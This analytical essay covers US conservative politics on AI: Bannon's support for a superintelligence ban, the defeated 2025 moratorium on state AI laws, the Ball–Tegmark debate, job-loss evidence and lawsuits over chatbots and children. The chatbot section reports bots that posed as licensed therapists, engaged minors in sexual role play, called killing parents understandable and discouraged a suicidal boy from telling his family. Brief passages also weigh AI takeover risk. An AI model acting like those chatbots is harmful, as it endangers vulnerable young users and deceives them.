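Companies have so far needed other people. Workers can strike, customers can leave, and governments can tax a company or break it up. If machines could do every job better than humans, including soldiering and programming, the machines' owners would no longer need anyone's cooperation, and ordinary people would lose the leverage to bargain or revolt.

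Tegmark attributed a version of this worry to Bannon in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the debate that Shapira hosted. He said that signers "from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders" feared a superintelligence that left American workers dependent on handouts. He added that people like Sanders saw such handouts as part of the greatest concentration of power in history, in the hands of "a tiny clique in San Francisco". Tegmark's account is second-hand, and as an organiser he wanted to show that his coalition had something in common, but it fits what Bannon says about feudalism.

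The argument that superintelligence would shift power to its owners assumes that they would keep control of it, which Tegmark doubts. People could not lose power to both the superintelligence and its owners, but someone who doesn't know which will happen can reasonably fear both. The argument also assumes that a few owners would build superintelligence well before their rivals, and that no government would seize it first.

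Bannon therefore has to rely on the superintelligence statement's condition about public buy-in. The other condition, a scientific consensus that engineers could control superintelligence, would in his view only make the oligarchs more dangerous.

### The moratorium on state laws

The companies pushed in Washington in the spring of 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and lost. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the moratorium the year before. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, took it up at a hearing, and a House committee put it into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, admitted on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing that the moratorium was in it.

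Supporters of the tax bill provision to override state AI laws argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down while China caught up. Sacks called the provision the "correct small government position" (Birnbaum and Seddiq, *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*, 2025). It was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

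The measure's right-wing opponents had several reasons, and not all of them distrusted AI. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other governors wrote that they supported Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" but would not give up their power to protect citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, pointed out that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI and would not meet again for two years. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also names the Republican senators Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the rebels. The Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank, opposed the measure too. Thierer, who was on the losing side, told AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" had made the difference.

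In the last weekend of June, Cruz made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had been the measure's leading critic in the party. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of performers' likenesses. States that broke it would lose access to a $500 million fund. On Monday morning Davis called Bannon, told him the compromise was worse than the original, and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Davis later said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times that day. Bannon also called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she backed out of the deal.

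At the same time, campaign groups passed the Senate leadership a legal analysis by the research group LawAI, which had concluded that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. By nine that evening Blackburn had filed an amendment with a Democrat, Maria Cantwell, to remove the moratorium altogether. Davis was meanwhile urging Trump's staff to keep the president quiet. Republican senators waited through the night for a statement from Trump that would give them political cover, but none came. At about four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment. Cruz voted for it too, although he told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

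Republican staffers and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's chief government affairs officer, broadly agreed the next morning, so the institute knew how useful Bannon was more than three months before he signed its statement. But Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her, and the legal analysis alone could have changed her mind. The opposition was also weaker than the margin suggests, because four Republican defections were enough to defeat the measure, and after that the other senators had little reason to defend an unpopular cause.

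The senators were not voting on superintelligence either. Transformer observed that Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium while she thought it spared child safety and creators, and guessed that the Senate would have passed one that blocked only laws against extreme risks. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* similarly concluded that fear of catastrophe had essentially nothing to do with the defeat. In July 2025, distrust of the companies was strong enough to defeat a measure that favoured them, but forbidding them to build something would go much further.

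### The executive order and the FRONTIER Act

The moratorium's supporters tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, suggested adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and the White House considered an order to withhold federal money from states that regulated AI. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, called the defence-bill plan "an insult to voters", and Hawley and Sanders also objected, as Nusca (2025) reported in *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*. UnHerd (2025) placed Bannon on the same side as Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

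Bannon warned that catering to the technology companies was "a trap for Trump", according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025). Trump nevertheless signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, after the White House had failed twice in Congress. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

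The order did not repeal any state law, and lawyers dispute how far a president can override state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that neither Trump nor a federal agency has the authority to do so. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

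Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Colorado, however, loosened its rules. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI Act, the state replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a law based mainly on notices. Butler's group said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

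In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed preempting some state AI laws for three years in June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but would not affect state protections for minors. This is close to the bargain that Transformer thought the Senate would have accepted in 2025. On 19 November 2026 Trahan called for a version that would let states keep stricter rules. At the end of November Congress had not passed a preemption law, and Democrats were due to take over the House in January.

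### What else Bannon wants

Besides a prohibition, Bannon wants the government to vet models, which he asked Trump for in May 2026. Vetting would require the companies to show officials what their systems can do. He has also called for breaking up the largest technology companies, and he complained to Douthat that the country had "allowed these monopolies to exist". On his programme he argues for higher taxes on the wealthy and lower taxes on the working class, which would give the public a share of the industry's gains but no say in how it is run.

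By September 2026 Bannon was also backing a proposal by Sanders and the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new data centres, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal. The ban goes well beyond the superintelligence statement, since medical tools and chatbots need data centres too. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and a Trump donor, replied that "BBC radicals", meaning Bernie, Bannon and the Chinese Communist Party, wanted America to lose.

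### Who would enforce a ban?

Bannon has called for the "deconstruction" of the administrative state for a decade, and he told Inskeep that Musk's cost-cutting project offered a chance to take down some of the regulatory apparatus. But enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require government officials with the power to inspect data centres, demand company records and decide when a model had become too capable. A conservative who remembers how officials pressed the platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 has reason to hesitate before giving officials that power over AI.

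Bannon wants to work through the president. SAN contrasts him with Greg Casar, a progressive congressman who wants Congress to set the limits. Bannon's preference makes sense for a populist, because voters elect the president but not the heads of agencies. But it gives the decision to the official the companies have the best access to. In May 2026 technology billionaires talked Trump out of signing an AI executive order that many in Washington had considered settled, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The companies had lost in the Senate, where Bannon's listeners could call their own senators, and did better when they had to persuade only Trump.

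Many of Bannon's allies helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in the name of states' rights, but a ban on superintelligence would have to be national, because a company could move its computers out of any state that passed one. They can hold both positions if they want Washington to set a minimum and let states go further.

Free-market conservatives also warn that regulation tends to protect the largest firms, which can afford lawyers and compliance departments that start-ups cannot. This warning applies less to a ban on superintelligence than to most rules, because only very rich companies could try to build it. Microsoft and Meta also did not act in 2025 as if they expected to profit from state regulation. But a ban could still keep today's leaders ahead, because they would keep their customers for permitted products and no newcomer could overtake them by building something radically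 better.

Distrust of the companies' owners is at least as good a reason for antitrust law as for prohibition. A break-up would reduce the power that Google and Meta have now, whereas a ban would only stop them from adding to it. But splitting the leading laboratories into a dozen smaller ones might make the race among them more reckless. A populist could want both policies, but to put the ban first he has to believe that superintelligence would be far worse than the existing monopolies. If ownership is his only objection, he could accept a publicly owned superintelligence.

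### Ball against Tegmark

Dean Ball had left the administration for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, when he debated the statement with Tegmark in November 2025. He first objected that a ban needs a legal definition and that any definition would cover things people want. His example was a system that could solve the outstanding problems of mathematics and reason about law better than any lawyer. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would pose the dangers Tegmark feared. He thought lawmakers would end up banning whichever future version of GPT sounded too scary.

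Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It could require companies to show independent experts that a powerful system would not cause certain harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. He compared this to the rules for nuclear reactors, under which, he said, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. He also defended the statement's vagueness as deliberate. He argued that people agreed child pornography should be illegal before experts settled the definitions, and that the statement was meant to create the same kind of political will.

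Ball doubted that regulators could certify something so general. He said that aviation officials check whether a plane's engines and other parts meet known standards, and don't require the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash. Nobody has such standards for a general intelligence. He also expected other interests to capture the regulator. Union representatives on the panel, for example, might reject a useful model because it would displace workers. Tegmark "totally" agreed that this could happen, and proposed starting with one light requirement, a quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the US government. This concession conflicts with the position of Bannon, who would want the regulator to consider jobs.

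They also disagreed about when to regulate. Ball prefers to let people use a technology, settle claims for damage in court and write standards based on experience. He admitted that lawsuits cannot deal with a catastrophe that costs more than any company owns, but for biological weapons he would rather put controls on physical bottlenecks, such as the laboratories that make DNA to order. Tegmark replied that learning from mistakes worked for cars but would not work for hydrogen bombs, because even one mistake would be unacceptable. Their estimates of the danger explain much of the disagreement. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent, which makes almost any expensive precaution seem unjustified. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if nobody regulates superintelligence.

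Ball said in his closing statement that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself, which was fair. Tegmark had mostly defended a licensing system that would let a company build a superintelligence once experts accepted its safety case. The public would have no veto under such a system, and the superintelligence would still belong to one of the men Bannon distrusts.

From a populist's point of view, Ball's most serious objection is that a ban would create a monopoly, perhaps a cartel of governments. He argued that researchers cannot determine by speculation whether a superintelligence is safe, so somebody has to build at least large parts of one, and under a ban only a "specially sanctioned group" could do so. Tegmark pointed out that scientists already do their most dangerous biological research in special laboratories with prior approval, but this comparison leaves open who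 would run the equivalent for AI.

When Shapira asked Ball for his own nightmare, Ball described something very like techno-feudalism. As in the Middle Ages, a few rulers would control a tool of violence, a protected middle class would live off its legal privileges, and a large underclass would have little power over its own life. Bannon expects private owners to bring this about unless the state stops them, whereas Ball thinks licensing would make it more likely. A ban that also covered government laboratories would avoid the sanctioned monopoly. But if Ball is right about how safety research works, it would also prevent the experiments needed to satisfy the scientists, so the ban might never end.

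## Jobs and the working family

Bannon named Dario Amodei among the men who should not control AI, but he took up Amodei's warning about jobs on the day it appeared. In May 2025 Amodei told reporters that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which reported the warning, also quoted Bannon as saying that office and technology jobs for people under 30 would be "eviscerated". Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) reports that on *War Room* he predicted "mass unemployment" among the same young people unless the country acted early.

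Amodei also described a possible future in which medicine cures cancer, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, the government balances its budget and a fifth of the population has no job. The government could tax that growth and send the money to people without jobs to keep them out of poverty. National conservatives reject that remedy because they think people also need work for reasons other than income.

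### Work, marriage and independence

Hawley set out those reasons at NatCon in September 2025, where he called a good job "the heart of" a good life. He argued that a man without work cannot support a wife or children, provide for his future or have the satisfaction of earning something for himself, and so "is not free". A government allowance might feed the man's children as well as a wage does, but he would be living on whatever the government chose to give him.

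Some evidence links men's work to marriage. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that marriage and births among young adults declined in parts of America where Chinese imports destroyed factory jobs held mostly by men. But those men lost wages as well as work, so the finding does not show which loss caused the decline. When the fracking boom raised the pay of men without degrees, Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson found that births increased but marriages did not. Losing work may break up families, or stop them from forming, more reliably than good jobs restore them.

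Hawley expected driverless vehicles to put 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", and robots and software to then replace workers in factories, fast-food restaurants and bank branches. He also cited a chief executive's forecast, evidently Amodei's, about the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He asked whether the new jobs that AI enthusiasts promise meant "sweeping floors at a data center". The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! mocked him for treating AI as mostly a transhumanist plot against working people. The mockery is partly fair, because driverless vehicles would threaten truckers' jobs whatever engineers believed about transhumanism. But this also means that Hawley's argument about jobs doesn't depend on a plot.

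People on the right disagreed about whose jobs AI threatened. The activist Charlie Kirk argued in May 2025 that people who work with their hands would probably be spared, and that the first victims would be college-educated Democrats, whose elites had long been "smug" about their economic security. If he was right, Republican voters had less to fear than Hawley thought. By December, according to AlterNet's summary of an Axios report, Bannon was warning that the technology elite threatened the jobs of much of Trump's base. A study by the consultancy McKinsey supports Hawley's view and Bannon's warning better than Kirk's argument. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 70 per cent of the employment in declining occupations is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, shops and transport.

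### Miller's argument

Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who confronted Palantir's Sankar at the conference, went further than Hawley in his own talk. He believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but when he discussed jobs, he set that aside and described what he took to be the industry's best case, in which people survive and the machines work as their makers hope.

Miller began with artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task at least as well as a smart human and at a competitive price. Such a system could also learn to control a human-shaped robot, so it could do manual work too and replace people in jobs "from bricklaying to brain surgery". Miller granted that economic growth would still create new kinds of work, but he argued that the machines would learn each new job faster than any person could retrain for it. He concluded that every human would be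 permanently unemployed within a few decades.

People would then need another source of income. Miller said the AI companies planned to earn all the money and pay most of it to the government, which would hand it out as welfare. He put the cost at $20 trillion a year, which is nearly $60,000 for every American and almost three times what the federal government now spends. He granted that the companies might pay this at first but doubted that they would keep paying for generations. Even if they did, husbands would no longer be breadwinners, children would be economic wards of the state, and family members would no longer need one another's work. Miller thought this would end the family as an economic unit and weaken the loyalty that grows out of mutual dependence.

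This last step proves less than Miller wanted. Retired couples live largely on government pensions and are still families, and Hawley himself has proposed a larger tax credit for parents. A national conservative can answer that a pension rewards past work and a tax credit supplements a wage, whereas a universal income would replace wages permanently. But families would depend much less on politicians if they owned shares in the AI companies and lived on the dividends. Miller did not discuss shared ownership, which would address his worry about who pays but would not give fathers work to do.

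He also compared AI to mass immigration, which his audience already opposed. He complained that officials who wanted stronger borders against foreigners were "giddy with delight" about companies growing alien minds in American data centres. He said these minds would take jobs, multiply from a few to billions, and never assimilate, marry, have children or worship God.

The comparison is stronger in one respect than Miller noticed. Economists usually answer complaints about immigrants taking jobs by pointing out that immigrants also create jobs when they rent homes, buy food and start businesses. An AI system doesn't rent a home or buy food, and although its owners spend their profits, a few rich owners may not spend them on things that ordinary workers make. The comparison is misleading in another respect, because immigrants choose to come and have rights once they arrive, whereas a company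 decides how many copies of an AI system to run and can switch them off, at least while it keeps control.

### Would there be new jobs?

Economists who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies rely mainly on history. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, explains their argument that previous technological revolutions destroyed some occupations but created new jobs and industries, and that total employment rose. Altman made the same point using the example of a lamplighter, who would find today's prosperity unimaginable even though his trade has vanished.

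Miller called this reply "copium", internet slang for a comforting excuse. He argues that the pattern held because displaced workers could learn other jobs and the machines that replaced them could not, as when electric lamps replaced lamplighters. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) give much the same explanation in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, crediting "the generality of human capability" with keeping people employed through earlier waves of technology. If a machine had that generality too, the historical record would be a poor guide to what came next. So the economists and Miller disagree mostly about whether anyone will build such a machine soon.

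Miller's conclusion still does not quite follow, because people can find work even when machines are better at everything. Suppose a company can use an hour of computing for either legal work worth $500 or bookkeeping worth $20. While computing is scarce, the company will use it for the legal work and leave the bookkeeping to people. But Miller expected the systems to copy themselves by the billion, so they would not be scarce. If running another machine costs almost nothing, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work, and the wage might be too low to live on. Miller's argument therefore depends as much on the price of chips and electricity as on the machines' intelligence.

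Some customers will also go on preferring a human nurse, priest or baseball player. How many people such preferences could employ is anyone's guess.

### Hall's objection

Wynton Hall of Breitbart News, who spoke on the same NatCon panel as Miller, raises a different conservative doubt. He argues that advocates of a universal basic income and redistribution use the fear of job loss to promote those policies. On this view, a conservative who repeats the most frightening forecasts may be helping the left promote them.

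Amodei's interview partly supports Hall. After predicting the loss of half the entry-level jobs, Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which the government would take perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. He also expected solutions to involve taxes on people like himself. Bannon and Hawley both used Amodei's forecast without taking up this remedy.

But a forecast can be true even if somebody wants to exploit it. Miller also despises universal income, and he would say the way to avoid it is to stop the machines that would make it necessary. Hall's warning is more useful as advice about tactics. Governments find it much easier to send out money than to prohibit a technology that rich companies want to build. If populists persuade the country that jobs are disappearing but fail to get their ban, they will have built much of the public support for the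 universal income they oppose.

Some Democrats also dislike relying on cash payments. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. His plan would address Hawley's complaint about men with no work to do, but many families would still depend on the government for their wages, and Hall would presumably recognise the plan as redistribution.

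### The labour market in late 2026

The mass unemployment that Bannon warned of had not arrived by the autumn of 2026. Unemployment was about 4 per cent, and employers were laying off 1 per cent of workers a month, close to the lowest rate on record. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that openings rose in October, largely in finance, insurance and professional services, where AI seems most likely to replace people. But one month of openings is weak evidence, and the hiring rate did not change.

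*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, compared with 319,000 construction jobs from building data centres. The layoffs come to about 5,000 a month in a country where employers let go of roughly 1.6 million people every month. The layoff count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, for example to free up cash or undo over-hiring in the pandemic. It could also be too low, because it misses companies that quietly stop recruiting.

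The best evidence of harm concerns hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

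This fits Bannon's warning about entry-level work better than any other finding, but the economists did not claim it proved that AI was the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and their sample shows a bigger effect than national surveys do. Rising interest rates and the shift to remote work may also have hurt young applicants, though the economists found that neither explained the whole pattern.

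Other researchers did not find the same trouble in unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the four previous years, because graduates look for their first jobs then. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree, even when the count included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. Even so, new graduates' unemployment rate was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before, according to SIEPR.

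Both sets of results can be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a hospital is missing from the first study's exposed occupations but counts as employed in the second. This is roughly consistent with the economists' historical argument, which predicts that young people who cannot enter one occupation will find another. Neither study measures whether they find one that Hawley would call a vocation.

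Estimates of jobs that employers never created depend heavily on which past trend the researcher uses as a baseline. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated in November 2026 that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have produced. Burning Glass's chief economist, Levanon, had earlier put the shortfall at about 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, using the trend from 2015 to 2019, which leaves out the financial crisis. Estimates also depend on how white-collar work is defined. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while AEI's *The AI Jobs Bloodbath That Keeps Getting Postponed* cites a count by The Economist in which it has grown by roughly 3 million since late 2022.

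Employers give a more positive account. In a spring 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 executives and recruiters, 46 per cent of those whose firms had at least explored AI said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, while 13 per cent said they had reduced it, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These percentages do not show how many jobs were gained or lost, because one bank that stops recruiting can outweigh dozens of small firms that each take on a trainee.

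Low layoffs may also be a poor guide to the next few years. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs, and he expects AI to displace about one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The five years in Amodei's forecast end in 2030, so the evidence of late 2026 cannot yet refute it, though it counts against anyone who said that the disaster had already begun.

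Even if the total number of jobs keeps growing, some workers can suffer badly, such as a parent with a mortgage in a town with one large employer. Ramírez and colleagues expect the economy to create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, but they estimate that about 11 million people may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

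### Does this justify banning superintelligence?

Most of what Hawley and Bannon feared could happen without superintelligence. A driverless lorry has to drive well, but it doesn't need to know law or medicine. The prohibition would not cover the software that may already have left young programmers without first jobs. Miller's scenario also begins below the prohibited level, because a machine that equalled a capable human in every job and cost less could take all those jobs without significantly outperforming anyone.

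Hawley's September 2025 proposals fit his worry about jobs more closely than a ban on superintelligence does. He wanted the law to reserve most jobs for humans, and said that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, act as legal agents or advise on critical medical treatment. He would also have made companies report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. The idea has some precedent, since America already reserves some work for licensed people, such as doctors and lawyers. But everyone else would pay higher prices to keep human truckers, and might have to accept more accidents if machines drove better. A trucker who knew that only the law kept him employed might also doubt that he had the meaningful work Hawley promised him.

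A supporter of the ban can still argue from jobs. While AI remains weaker than people at some things, displaced workers have other jobs to move to, and governments have time to help them. Superintelligence would close off those jobs too, perhaps all at once, and a law reserving jobs for humans would do little if the machines or their owners could overrule the government. The ban might also have to take effect before AI reaches superintelligence, since a company with a system as good as its best researchers could use it to build a better one. On this argument, the ban would keep other work available, but the country would still need policies like Hawley's for people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

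The ban would also have a drawback, which is clearest in Miller's best case. If the machines stayed under control, they might produce the cures and growth Amodei describes along with the unemployment, and a sick man might gladly give up his job for a cure. Because the statement makes public buy-in a condition of lifting the ban, voters would make that choice, and they might prefer to keep their work or decide the cures were worth more.

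## Children and chatbots

By 2025, several families were suing AI companies over the deaths and injuries of their children. The lawsuits gave pro-family conservatives a reason to care about AI that did not depend on predictions such as Bannon's of mass unemployment. Focus on the Family, a large evangelical organisation, discussed one of the cases in Daily Citizen's *ChatGPT ‘Coached’ 16-Yr-Old Boy to Commit Suicide, Parents Allege*, where a therapist on its staff warned that there would probably be others.

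### The lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that the bots took part in sexual role play, claimed to be licensed therapists and never urged him to seek human help when he confided suicidal thoughts (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025).

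A mother from East Texas, who testified as Jane Doe, had also sued. Her son, who has autism, had stopped eating, harmed himself and gone to live in a treatment centre. She said the chatbots had turned him against the family's church and described killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time. According to her, the company argued that a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15 capped its liability at $100. She and her husband had used parental controls and kept him off social media. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, dwelt on these precautions. They are a good answer to the common conservative objection to regulation that supervising children is a job for parents.

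Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August, according to Screenagers, an educational site about children and technology. His father, Matthew, told the senators that Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework. Over six months the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and it discouraged him from letting his family find out. OpenAI replied that Adam was too young to use the product under its terms and had bypassed its safety measures, according to Amy & T.J.'s podcast episode *OpenAI*.

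Transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote to a child who later died, but not whether the child would have lived if they had never used the chatbot. When a product has hundreds of millions of users, many of them will already be in despair. The parents' case is strongest where the messages were plainly dangerous regardless of what else was happening in the child's life.

### Meta's rules

The disclosure that most roused Republicans came on 14 August 2025, when the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed that Meta's internal rules had permitted its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*). Meta confirmed that the document containing the rules was authentic, according to The Daily Wire's *GOP Senators Push For Probe Into Meta’s AI Chatbot*. A spokesperson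 called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta had removed them, The American Bazaar reported.

Hawley asked on X whether there was anything "Big Tech won't do for a quick buck" and announced an investigation. In a letter to Zuckerberg dated 15 August, he cited a rule that reportedly let a chatbot call an eight-year-old's body "a work of art". He demanded every draft of the rules, and the names of those who had changed them, by 19 September. *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) includes the full letter.

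Other conservatives wanted more than an investigation. The Daily Signal's *AI Companions Are Harming Your Children* (2025) called for tighter regulation and also criticized Musk's xAI, whose female anime companion removed clothing to reward users' attention. *Ban AI chatbots for children*, by the Bull Moose Project, a populist group, dismissed Meta's promise to retrain its bots and called for a ban.

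Meta's document is better evidence of the company's conduct than any single conversation, because a chatbot can say something terrible that nobody at the company wanted. Meta employees had considered how the product should talk to children and had written in the document that flirtation was acceptable.

### The hearing of September 2025

Hawley held his hearing on 16 September, twelve days after he denounced transhumanism at NatCon. He summed up the companies' motive in one word, "profit". He had invited Zuckerberg, who neither came nor sent anyone. The senior Democrat, Dick Durbin, said that child safety online was one of the few issues on which the committee's most conservative and most liberal members agreed.

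Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, described tests in which his staff posed as teenagers. Even when they made obvious references to suicide to Meta's chatbot, only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help. He also asked Congress to protect states' right to make their own AI policies, a position he shared with Bannon in the dispute over preemption. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI all told NPR that they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer (*Their teenage sons died by suicide. Now they are sounding an alarm*, 2025).

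The parents asked for much less than a prohibition. Doe wanted safety testing and outside certification before companies released AI products to children, and the right to sue in open court. She said she was "not against AI" and compared these safeguards to seat belts. Garcia asked Congress to make companies put safety and transparency before profit. Raine wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son had used. None of the three mentioned superintelligence in their opening statements.

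IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* observed that child-safety advocates and AI safety advocates were finding more common ground. Both wanted companies to test their systems before release, although child-safety advocates were worried about lonely teenagers and AI safety advocates about human extinction.

### Bills on companion chatbots

On 28 October 2025, six days after the superintelligence statement came out, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. As introduced, the bill would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, after a campaign by bereaved parents. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) and Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* describe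 that campaign.

Days before the committee voted, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz introduced a separate proposal, the CHATBOT Act. Cruz had led the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI. His involvement shows that a senator can want rules for children's products and still want America to develop AI as fast as it can, so worrying about chatbots does not by itself make someone an opponent of the AI industry.

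Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI bill of rights" in December 2025, in sharp contrast to Trump's policy, according to WLRN's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’* (2025). Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that the bill would bar companion chatbots from talking to minors without a parent's consent and require reminders to users that the chatbots are not human. When Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws, DeSantis held a discussion with Sewell Setzer's parents and said that Florida would go ahead anyway, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025).

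The Florida Senate passed the bill by 35 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the House did not give its version a hearing. The Republican speaker, Daniel Perez, cited the White House and said that Washington should handle AI, according to WFSU's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis is bolstering his push for AI rules* (2026). DeSantis revived the bill for a special session at the end of April. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) treated the session as a test of how far Republican states would go. Children's deaths had persuaded almost every state senator to support the bill, but Republicans still disagreed about whether the states or Washington should regulate AI.

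### Florida and the Future of Life Institute

With the bill stalled, DeSantis turned to his own agencies. On 9 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced that he had directed them to work with it on two projects. One is a training course to help crisis counsellors recognise when a chatbot has contributed to someone's distress, and the other is a form that parents, teachers or anyone else can use to report harm from an AI product to the state. The institute called this the first formal partnership between a governor's office and a leading AI safety organisation (Hardin, 2026, *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner*).

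Both projects concern companion apps, and neither would slow the development of superintelligence. But they gave the institute a working relationship with one of the country's best-known Republican governors, on a subject where few voters would object. The institute says that officials will use the reports to shape future laws. The reports should help them find dangerous products, but complaints alone cannot establish how common the harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist who co-founded the institute with her husband, Max Tegmark, said evidence had shown "again and again" that these systems lead to suicidal and violent thoughts. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association had been more cautious at Hawley's hearing, where he called AI harmful to young people but said that its long-term effects needed much more research.

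### From chatbots to superintelligence

These harms support the prohibition only when combined with an argument about how technology companies behave. The companies released unsafe products to children to save time or money. Companies that do this with a chatbot will probably do the same with something far more powerful, and a superintelligence might be impossible to recall. So they should not be free to build one.

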